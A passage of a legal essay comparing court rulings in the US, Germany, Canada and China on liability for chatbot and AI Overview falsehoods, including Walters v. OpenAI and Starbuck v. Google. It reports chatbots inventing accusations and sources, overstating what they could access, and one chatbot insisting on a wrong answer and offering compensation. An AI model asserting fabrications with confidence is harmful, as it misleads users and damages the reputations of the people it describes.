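In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court rejected this first attempt to have the case dismissed. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons, so it is unclear what she made of the argument about probabilistic text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* notes that such unexplained rulings are common in state courts.

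OpenAI tried again that November, after both sides had gathered their evidence, by asking for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute. It dropped the spellchecker comparison, reduced its argument about publication to a footnote, and no longer questioned whether ChatGPT makes statements. It now argued that the outcome "would be the same if it involved a newspaper, book, or blog". The random-tile argument depends on chatbots being different from newspapers, so OpenAI had more or less abandoned it in the brief that won the case.

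Instead, OpenAI based its argument on what Riehl had seen. It had warned him in the terms of use, when he logged in, and under the text box, where a notice read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before SAF sued. Riehl had seen "flat-out fictional" answers before, and he testified that he could tell at once that the summary was wrong.

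ChatGPT's message about its cutoff date came too late to affect how Riehl first read the accusation against Walters. According to the timestamps that OpenAI cites, the message appeared 31 minutes after ChatGPT first declined to read the link, and ChatGPT had already produced the accusation by then. Walters argued that nothing showed Riehl knew about the cutoff earlier.

The messages about access were also inconsistent. In its list of warnings, OpenAI quotes an answer in which ChatGPT denied having direct access to websites' file systems. In the next sentence of that answer, ChatGPT offered to analyse files that were "publicly accessible on the internet", and the complaint was one of those files. OpenAI leaves that sentence out of the list but includes it earlier in its brief. Riehl testified that he didn't believe ChatGPT's message that it had no internet access, because other messages had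 convinced him that it did.

### Did Riehl believe it?

In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) compared OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…." He argued that libel law would be very different if including many disclaimers were enough to avoid liability.

OpenAI had cited several cases in which cautious wording protected a defendant. In one, an investor wrote that an audit of a company "should prove" fraud. Walters pointed out that this was a prediction, and that the caution was part of the sentence. OpenAI's notice applied to everything ChatGPT produced, while the sentences about Walters contained no hedge. This is a good distinction, and it fits the experiments in which doubt about a particular answer affected readers.

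Walters also quoted parts of the testimony that OpenAI had played down. Riehl called the accusation "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point." He asked his business partner, who agreed that it could be true and suggested checking with Gottlieb. Gottlieb said it was "completely made up, crazy, never happened", and Riehl testified that he didn't know the accusation was false until then.

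The two sides' accounts of Riehl are compatible. He knew immediately that ChatGPT had got SAF's complaint wrong, but he wondered whether it had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files that weren't public. OpenAI argues in a footnote that no reasonable user could have read the output that way.

I think Riehl's suspicion of Walters is the most interesting evidence in the case. Riehl knew that Walters had never been SAF's treasurer, had the real complaint, and distrusted ChatGPT, yet he still spent part of an afternoon having doubts about his friend. The accusation could have a stronger effect on a stranger. Riehl's friendship with Walters gave him some motive to exaggerate in his testimony, but he had no lawsuit in mind when he searched the web for the scandal, consulted his partner and phoned Gottlieb. He also typed, "is any of this real or is it all a fabrication", which suggests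 he treated the output as claims that could be true or false.

A law clinic at New York University sent the court a brief supporting neither side, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*. In it, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper for the claim that language models work with the form of language and don't understand it. They argued that the law should protect people harmed by the models' falsehoods, because people are inclined to trust them. Those who use the "stochastic parrot" argument as a defence draw the opposite conclusion.

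Musser and colleagues accepted that a user might have taken everything after ChatGPT's first refusal as "a flight of fancy" if ChatGPT hadn't then said that it *could* read the document and later called its own invention a "genuine legal complaint". They also cited a Georgia case in which someone accused the plaintiffs of an atrocious act but added "I'm not saying" they were responsible. The court held that this disclaimer didn't cancel the plain meaning of the accusation.

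### The ruling on meaning

Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists her three independent grounds: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI wasn't at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

On meaning, she held that the output didn't state "actual facts" to a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position". The ruling therefore depends on a particular reader who had the real document, knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up, and had seen it decline to open the link. An employer who looks up a job applicant is in a very different position:

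| What counted against Walters | Riehl in 2023 | An employer using a chatbot with search |
|---|---|---|
| General accuracy notices | Yes | Usually |
| Experience of invented answers | Yes | Varies |
| A message that the chatbot couldn't open the source | Yes | Only if the search fails |
| A knowledge cutoff before the events | Yes | Matters much less |
| The real document to compare | Yes | Rarely |

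Only the general notices would reliably carry over, and Cason didn't have to decide whether they would be enough by themselves.

She doesn't seem to have relied on how language models generate text. In the passages that Loeb & Loeb and other commentators summarise or quote, she reasons from the warnings, the cutoff and Riehl's knowledge. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the warning in OpenAI's terms about "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", which is the nearest thing to an argument about sampling. But that passage is about what OpenAI had told its users, and it would have mattered just as much if the terms had given a different reason for the mistakes.

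(Bar and Bench also reports that the claim failed because Riehl never spread the accusation. Loeb & Loeb doesn't list this among the grounds, and it would be a strange one, since showing the accusation to Riehl was the publication that Walters was suing over.)

Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl wouldn't have believed the output was stating actual facts "without attempting to verify it". This sentence in the ruling helps the defence less than it first appears to, because it describes a careful person who has read a factual claim and isn't sure whether to accept it.

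Georgia law partly explains why Cason treated the two questions as one. A plaintiff there can lose if the reader didn't take the statement in a defamatory sense, and OpenAI cited cases that apply this rule to readers who didn't believe what they read. Under such a rule, Riehl's disbelief counts against Walters even if the words were a clear accusation.

### Fault and damages

Walters would still have lost if Judge Cason had found that ChatGPT accused him of embezzlement. To show negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters didn't call an expert.

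Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew that it made things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, which would make the company liable for every error however careful it had been. That description of the argument seems right, though it leaves open how much care is enough. Musser and colleagues suggested that courts could judge a model's design before release as they judge the design of a product, and the company's supervision after release as they judge an employer's supervision of an agent.

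Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. By his own account, his radio programme draws 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment. He therefore had to prove actual malice. OpenAI argued that its warnings to users showed care. Walters argued that the same warnings showed the company was fully aware that it was spreading falsehoods, and quoted Sam Altman as saying that he probably trusts ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

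Cason agreed with OpenAI. As AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains, she looked for evidence that somebody at OpenAI could have known that this particular output was probably false. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes wasn't enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI knew a fifth of ChatGPT's statements about people were false. Any one statement would still probably be true, so the company wouldn't be aware that it was probably false.

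This reasoning creates a problem for the random-tile argument. If ChatGPT produced accusations the way a player draws tiles, almost all of them would be false, and OpenAI would know it. If a company makes this comparison but fails to persuade the court that readers see no factual claim in the output, it has supplied some of the evidence for actual malice itself.

OpenAI's brief has a similar tension. OpenAI argued that no reasonable person could take the output as describing actual facts about Walters. A few pages later, it had to connect the output to his public role to show that he was a public figure for the purposes of this case, so it argued that embezzlement from a gun-rights group would "affect his credibility as an advocate for gun rights". Words that nobody takes as fact don't usually affect anyone's credibility, though lawyers can argue in the alternative, and the public-figure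 argument concerns only what Walters was accused of.

Walters agreed in his deposition that he wasn't claiming any harm, and he had written to a friend about the "massive publicity" the lawsuit brought him. Georgia law presumes damage when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but Cason held that Walters's testimony rebutted the presumption. He also couldn't recover punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

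Walters replied that a retraction would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and a company has no obvious way to retract what its chatbot wrote in a finished conversation. He had a point about Riehl. But a person who asks for a correction also notifies the company that its system is producing falsehoods about them, and that notice became important in Starbuck's case.

### How far the ruling reaches

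Goldman, a law professor who usually defends internet companies against this sort of claim, called the lawsuit "terrible" and thought Walters should have dropped it as soon as he admitted he had suffered no harm. He therefore drew only limited lessons from the case, namely that a user's knowledge that chatbots hallucinate may make a defamatory meaning less likely, and that a company isn't automatically liable for every hallucination. He also noted that the court counted OpenAI's disclaimers in its favor, and that "this litigation genre is moot" if disclaimers are enough.

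Cason considered the disclaimers together with everything else Riehl knew, so another judge could follow her and still find that a notice under the text box doesn't protect a company when an ordinary reader lacks that knowledge.

Goldman also had doubts about the negligence ruling. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry's standard and will therefore tend to meet it, while a small company might not.

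AEI was more enthusiastic about the ruling, arguing that it gives companies a reason to warn users and reduce errors. AEI also argued that it gives journalists a reason to check what chatbots produce, since a newspaper that printed a chatbot's accusation could lose a libel suit. That reasoning holds for journalists, but libel law gives an employer no reason to check an accusation before quietly rejecting an applicant, because the employer publishes nothing. The applicant may never hear about the accusation, and on AEI's view probably couldn't recover damages from the chatbot's maker.

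### Starbuck v. Google

The facts in Starbuck v. Google favor the plaintiff more than those in Walters did. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI systems, dated between August 14 and October 17 that year. Among them were false reports that he had a criminal record, that several women had accused him of sexual assault, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the systems made up the claims and their sources. Google doesn't contend that any of the 22 outputs is true.

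Four of the outputs, over 12 days, placed Starbuck at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The error about Walters disappeared when two people repeated the prompts, but this one recurred. A recurring false claim has some cause besides chance, which could be the model's training, pages the system found, or leading questions. The list of outputs doesn't show which.

On July 24, 2026, Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the facts alleged in the complaint and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. The ruling therefore lets Starbuck collect evidence but does little to show who should win.

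For the purposes of its motion, Google assumed that AI output "can be defamatory", so Adams had no reason to consider the random-tile argument and took no position on it. Google argued instead about who had read the outputs, what its employees knew and whether Starbuck had suffered harm. It could still raise the random-tile argument later, but a defendant might be expected to lead with a simple argument that would end every case of this kind.

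Google relied heavily on Walters. (Matthew Macdonald, who argued the motion for Google, is also listed as a lawyer on OpenAI's winning brief.) Google took two tests from Cason's ruling: whether the context would mislead a reasonable reader, and whether the actual reader believed the statement. Adams held that Walters was "inapposite", meaning it didn't fit the case.

The test about actual belief fails in Delaware, where a plaintiff has to show that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, but not that anyone believed it. Riehl's disbelief, which greatly helped OpenAI in Georgia, would not have been decisive there.

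Cason had applied the reasonable-reader test after the parties had exchanged evidence and questioned witnesses, so she knew what Riehl had seen and in what order. Adams had only the complaint, which didn't mention Google's warnings. Google asked the court to take notice of them anyway. Adams declined because nothing yet showed which warnings had appeared, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. This seems wise given how Google displays its warnings, because a reader who sees a notice beside an answer is in a different position from one who would have had to click "Show more" to find it.

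Adams and Cason also drew different conclusions from similar behaviour. Starbuck alleges that a woman asked him whether an assault allegation she had read about was true, and that another person "expressed belief" that he had been at the riot. Adams thought that people who ask for confirmation haven't immediately dismissed what they read. Cason had treated Riehl's need to verify the output as a reason to think it wasn't stating facts. Adams's reading is more natural, since people don't bother to confirm text they think is meaningless.

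### The chatbot as a witness

Starbuck relied on Google's own AI to show that other people had seen the falsehoods. He alleges that it "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

Google replied that this admission was unreliable because Starbuck's whole case was that the AI makes up stories about him. Adams didn't find the allegation incredible enough to ignore, since the AI might keep track of what it tells people. Without the 2.8 million users, Starbuck would have had much less to show that anyone else had read the 22 outputs.

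The number is probably a hallucination. A language model works from its training and the text it is given, and neither would normally include a count of what other users have read. The AI could have the figure only if Google kept such a count and fed it into the conversation. The number's exactness is not evidence that it is accurate, since ChatGPT also supplied a case number for Gottlieb v. Walters. Google's own records should be a much better source, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

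Both sides trust the chatbot selectively. Starbuck needs it to be wrong about his past but right about Google's users and motives, which it had no obvious way of knowing about. Google wants the court to disregard what its AI wrote about Google, while millions of people use Google's AI to look things up. Trusting a source on one subject and not on another can be sensible, but it requires a reason, and neither side has offered a very good one.

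Even so, both sides treat the sentence about 2,843,917 users as a claim of fact. Starbuck offers it as true, and Google objects that it may well be false. The random-tile argument would imply that the sentence makes no claim, but Google didn't raise that objection.

### What Google knew

The largest difference from Walters is that Starbuck complained first. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him, but wrote in February 2024 that she hadn't been able to help and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Starbuck complained to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 outputs came after those complaints.

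Adams held that this was enough for the claim of actual malice to go forward. A plaintiff can prove malice with circumstantial evidence, including a defendant's refusal to correct something it knows to be wrong. Starbuck will eventually have to show that the particular people responsible for the outputs knew or suspected that they were false. Google objected that he had written to its lawyers and not its engineers, but Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no part in policing the AI.

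The letters' value as evidence depends on their contents, which the complaint doesn't reveal. If they mentioned the false claim about January 6, Google had a warning about a specific error before its AI repeated it four times. If the AI first made the claim about a shooting in October, the letters could hardly have warned Google about it. A company can know that its system keeps producing false claims about one man without knowing what the next one will be. Cason's approach, which focuses on the specific output, would seem to excuse the company for each new claim. That would be a strange result, because any one complaint would count for less as the system produced more new false claims.

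Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule that required this. One crude remedy is to block answers that name a person. Musser and colleagues cite a 2024 news report about names that made ChatGPT "grind to a halt". This would stop the false accusations, but it would also block all accurate answers about the person and anyone else with the same name.

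Starbuck still has much to prove. His lawyer conceded that the two people who approached him would have to be named and questioned, and that finding them is "probably our problem". If the case reaches a ruling on the evidence, the court could decide how much a warning protects a company when the reader, unlike Riehl, has no special knowledge, and whether a company that ignores complaints can still claim that it didn't know.

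### Meta and Wolf River Electric

Starbuck had sued Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot also placed him at the Capitol riot. They settled that August, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. No court ruled on whether the output was defamatory.

Wolf River Electric v. Google may be a better test than any of these. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, sued over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says customers cancelled their contracts because of what they read.

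If Wolf River can prove that customers cancelled because of Google's summary, it will have two things Walters lacked, readers who acted on the falsehood and a measurable loss. Its customers had looked up a contractor on Google. They hadn't pushed a chatbot past a refusal, and they presumably had no copy of a real lawsuit to compare with the summary. The case could also decide how much care a company owes to a business that isn't a public figure, because such a plaintiff can often win by proving negligence. Google could reply that the customers should have checked the summary, or that they would have left anyway. But if several customers cancelled their solar panels because of the summary, Google would have more trouble arguing that no reasonable reader could take it as fact.

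## Courts in Germany, Canada and China

Two German publishers have already won a case much like Wolf River's. On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop publishing AI Overviews that linked them to scams, and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

One publisher runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other is owned by the first and publishes books and magazines, mostly about technology and history. When people typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German for "scam". On January 20, that search produced an overview that began "Yes, Verlagshaus24 … is known for dubious business practices". It then listed signs of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and gave advice for anyone who received a bill. Six days later, another overview added a story about invoices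 for "Premium Gold" packages.

Google's system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that warned about one of those companies and didn't mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies.

The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on February 10 still produced similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

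### Whose statement it was

German law treats a company that makes an unlawful statement more strictly than one that only helps people find it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine has to act only after it is told about an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody could navigate the internet without search engines, and that having to check every page would threaten the existence of search engines. Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews, because they only display what other websites contain.

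The Munich court disagreed. The overview answered the query with a "Yes", arranged the material under its own headings and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could check such a text against those pages without contacting the people who wrote them. People can manage with links alone, so the argument that the internet would be unusable didn't apply. The court also thought that the publishers would otherwise lack adequate legal protection, since they couldn't sue the linked websites over statements that appeared only in the overview.

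The publishers had complained, so the court left open whether a company's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), thinks this may matter more to search companies in practice than whose statement the overview was.

The Munich court did not have to find that anyone at Google meant to accuse the publishers, because it followed the Federal Constitutional Court, which looks for the meaning that a statement has for "an unbiased and reasonable audience" and treats the speaker's intention as irrelevant. Under that test, the speaker claim fails whether or not chatbots have beliefs.

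### What readers were supposed to check

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The judges conceded that this might be true, but held that a company isn't excused from liability because its readers could have disproved a statement. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, where a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself even if the article inside is more accurate. The overview was "a self-contained statement", and nothing in it warned that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

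Checking the law firm's article might not have helped. According to the overviews, Verlagshaus24 operated under several names, including those of the other companies, so even a careful reader who found a warning about a different company could easily have taken it as confirmation.

The court's finding about warnings applies to the overviews it saw. Google sometimes displays a notice that AI can make mistakes, and the judgment mentions a three-dot icon that opens a box with more information. The court didn't say whether a prominent notice would have changed the result. The rule about magazine covers suggests that the notice would at least have to appear where people read the accusation, not behind a click.

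The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google repeated the argument after losing the case, saying in a statement that "people can dig deeper and verify".

### Opinions that nobody holds

The court then sorted the accusations into facts and opinions. It counted a statement as factual if evidence could show whether it was true, such as the claim that the shop kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. Google had to prove the damaging factual claims and couldn't. It submitted bad customer reviews, but the court held that anonymous reviews don't prove their contents are true.

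The court classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which should have helped Google, because Germany's constitution protects even unfounded opinions. Courts weigh that protection against the harm to the other side. The judges gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because the opinion was "the result of an algorithm" rather than anybody's conviction, and because Google had published it mainly as part of its business.

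The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, so the ruling does not deny all AI output protection as opinion. Its second reason for ruling against Google, which it called decisive, was that the opinion rested on a false connection with the other companies. A harsh opinion based on true facts might have had a better chance of protection.

Still, Google's case was weaker because nobody believed what the overview said. Wills expected a lack of belief to cause a similar problem for the English defence of honest opinion. Defendants who use the random-tile argument offer the lack of belief as an excuse, but it excludes a company from legal protection meant for people's convictions.

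The court defined an opinion by the speaker's personal relationship to what they say. An algorithm has no such relationship, so by that definition the overview contained no opinions. The court determined the meaning of the words by how readers would understand them, so it would have been more consistent to ask only whether readers would take them as a judgment.

The publishers lost on two points. The court didn't think it was very damaging to report that they worked with a debt collection agency, so they had to disprove the claim themselves, and they hadn't. They also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court held that neither overview contained this. That seems to be a mistake. The official German text, LG München I (2026), reproduces the first overview, and its last sentence warns of a well-known scam that does exactly that. (LG stands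 for Landgericht, a regional court. People also misreport documents that are in front of them.)

### Variation and the appeal

Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because its system no longer displayed the disputed texts. The court agreed that overviews vary, but took this as a reason to grant the injunction. Even by Google's own account, nobody could be sure the algorithms wouldn't produce the accusations again, and Google hadn't signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

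Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The ruling isn't final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No appeal decision seems to have been published by early December 2026. Because this is a preliminary injunction, an appeal can go only as far as the higher regional court.

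The Federal Court of Justice may consider the subject under a different area of law, the law of unfair competition. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno mentions a ruling of May 12, 2026, based on that law, in which the higher regional court in Hamm allowed an appeal to the federal court.

### Grok and Campact

A Hamburg court had already dealt with the claim about readers in a single paragraph. On August 6, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with "a high share from federal funds". Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly. Its funding comes from private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

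In LG Hamburg (2025), the judges banned the claim in an order of September 23. They saw no reason to assume that people on X discount a post because an AI wrote it. Because Grok described its statements as based on facts, they reasoned, users would give them particular weight. The judges also held that xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on Grok's account.

The Hamburg court reasonably used Grok's description of itself only as evidence of what readers had been told about the source. Starbuck, by contrast, needed a chatbot's account of Google's motives to be true. A company that lets its chatbot produce claims about its own reliability has little ground to object when people believe them.

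The order is weak evidence on harder questions because it is only nine short paragraphs long, the court issued it without a hearing, and xAI submitted nothing to show that the claim about Campact was true. The injunction was also provisional, and xAI could still contest it.

### The surgeons who lost

In Frankfurt, plastic surgeons complained about an overview on penis enlargement. It wrongly stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outside. They actually cut ligaments that hold the penis in place. The surgeons feared that the description would put patients off, which seems likely.

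The surgeons lost their case against Google on September 10, 2025. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* explains that bullet points further down in the overview described the ligaments correctly. The court found that a reader of the whole overview would understand the operation, so the text was "ultimately not false". The judges considered it "entirely possible" that a false overview could be unlawful, and they doubted Google's claim that it had no influence over the text. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* notes that the surgeons had sued under antitrust law, which other companies could also use against false AI texts.

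The Frankfurt court expected readers to continue to the bullet points, while the Munich court didn't expect them to open the links. These positions are compatible because the bullet points were part of the overview and the links led elsewhere. The rest of the text also corrected the bad sentence in the Frankfurt case but added more accusations in the Munich case. An overview whose correction appears only after the reader clicks "Show more" would be a harder case.

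Google won the Frankfurt case, but the ruling does not support the random-tile argument, because a court can find that a text is "ultimately not false" only if the text makes a claim.

### Perfume in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about the same feature. A perfume company had complained that users who asked for "scent twins" of its brands got lists of cheap imitations with links to the sellers. LG Berlin II (2026) describes the technology much as Volokh's critics did, as a system that calculates which sequences of words probably fit the query and generates each answer afresh, so nobody can reliably reproduce an answer.

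But the court decided the case on a different ground. European trademark law applies only if a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication. The judges held that Google only provides the technical means for presenting what other people have published. They held that it doesn't steer the content of the overviews or give the impression of advertising perfume.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, finds them reconcilable. The Berlin texts largely stayed within their sources, while the Munich texts contained invented connections. The Berlin court also thought that an ordinary user sees an overview as a search and information format. This view helped Google in a dispute about advertising, but it would hurt a defendant who has to argue that the answers convey no information.

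Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and notes that search engines have always used automated processes to rank and organise information. It also warns that companies will restrict their systems too much if they are held liable for every generated text. That warning is fair, but the comparison with ranking doesn't fit the Munich case so well. Ranking could have put the law firm's article in a misleading place in a list of links, but it couldn't have added the publishers' name to the article.

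### A wrong answer about a fare

Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) concerned a chatbot's wrong answer about an airline's policy, rather than damage to anyone's reputation. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied a few days later. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this.

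British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

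Like Google, Air Canada argued that the customer could have followed the link. The tribunal rejected this argument too, although this link did lead to the right answer. It saw no reason why customers should know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The case shows that a customer can reasonably rely on a machine's answer without anyone establishing what, if anything, the machine believed. It has little to do with sampling, though. Moffatt's conversation predates ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. An airline is also an obvious authority on its own fares, whereas OpenAI isn't an authority on R.R.'s criminal record.

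### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The claim that a language model is not a speaker was more successful in China. According to Chinese reports from January 2026, a user called Liang asked a chatbot about a university and got wrong information about its campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

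The court held that the offer wasn't a declaration of the company's will. An AI system isn't a legal person and can't commit itself to anything. The company hadn't used the chatbot to announce an offer of its own, and hadn't indicated that it would be bound by whatever the chatbot wrote. The court treated the wrong information about the campus as a separate claim, and asked whether the company had been careless and whether Liang had suffered a loss. It rejected that claim too, partly because the company had warned users about errors and taken steps to reduce them.

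A company sued for libel over its chatbot's output might quote the first half of this ruling to argue that the chatbot's accusations, like its promises, are not the company's own.

Whether anyone intended to be bound matters more for promises than for factual statements. "I will pay you 100,000 yuan" is worth something only if somebody then owes the money, and people don't normally acquire debts without intending to, or at least appearing to. A statement such as "The campus is in the city centre" can mislead a student even if nobody owes anything. Similarly, if a pub landlord's parrot squawks "Free beer tonight", customers can't demand a pint. But if a parrot that is usually right squawks that Jones waters his beer, customers may avoid Jones's pub, and he then loses money whether or not anyone intended to be bound.

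Improving a chatbot's accuracy about universities to 99% would make it a good source on them, but would not make its offers of compensation any more binding.

The line between a statement of fact and a promise isn't always clear. Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy, and a statement about what a company will do for its customers is close to a promise. The tribunal treated the answer as false information, but it awarded Moffatt the difference between the full and discounted fares, roughly what he would have received if the answer had been binding.

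The Hangzhou ruling also does not rule out machines making commitments for a company. An airline has to honour a ticket sold by its software, even if no employee knows about the sale, because the airline set up the software to sell seats. Liang's chatbot was set up to answer questions, not to award compensation, and answering questions is the function that matters when it accuses somebody of a crime.

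### Differences in law and in views of AI

The rulings line up with the three claims like this:

| Ruling | The text is random | Nobody asserts it | No reasonable reader takes it as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | A reason for an injunction | Rejected | Rejected |
| Hamburg | Not discussed | Rejected | Rejected |
| Frankfurt | Not decisive | Doubted | Rejected by implication |
| Berlin | Noted but not relied on | Partly accepted, for trademarks | Not at issue |
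| Moffatt | Not raised | Rejected | Rejected |
| Hangzhou | Not decisive | Accepted for the promise | Accepted only for the promise |

Vetrugno sees the rulings from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as converging, because courts applying different statutes keep reaching the same conclusion. This slightly overstates the agreement, since it leaves out Berlin and the Frankfurt claimants lost. But none of the six courts excused a company on the grounds that its system produces text by chance.

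Differences in law explain much of the rest. The publishers in Munich wanted an injunction, for which German law requires neither fault nor proof of financial loss, and Google had to prove the damaging claims. Mark Walters sued for damages in Georgia and had to prove fault. Two of the three grounds on which he lost, the lack of fault and the lack of damages, wouldn't have mattered in Munich. On the third, a German court would have asked how an unbiased audience understood the text, rather than how someone with Riehl's knowledge did.

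The claimants' positions also differed. Moffatt and Liang had used the chatbots themselves, so a company could at least argue that they had seen its warnings and links. The publishers, Campact and R.R. had not agreed to anything.

One disagreement does seem to be about AI itself. The Munich court held that only Google has influence over its algorithms, the Frankfurt court doubted that Google lacks influence over the results, and the Berlin court held that Google doesn't steer the content. Each is partly right, because Google chooses the model, the training and the sources the system can search, but no employee chooses the sentence that a particular user will read. How much control a court finds therefore depends on whether it looks at the system or the individual sentence. Looking at the system is more useful to somebody falsely accused of running a scam, because only changing the system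 can prevent it from repeating the accusation.
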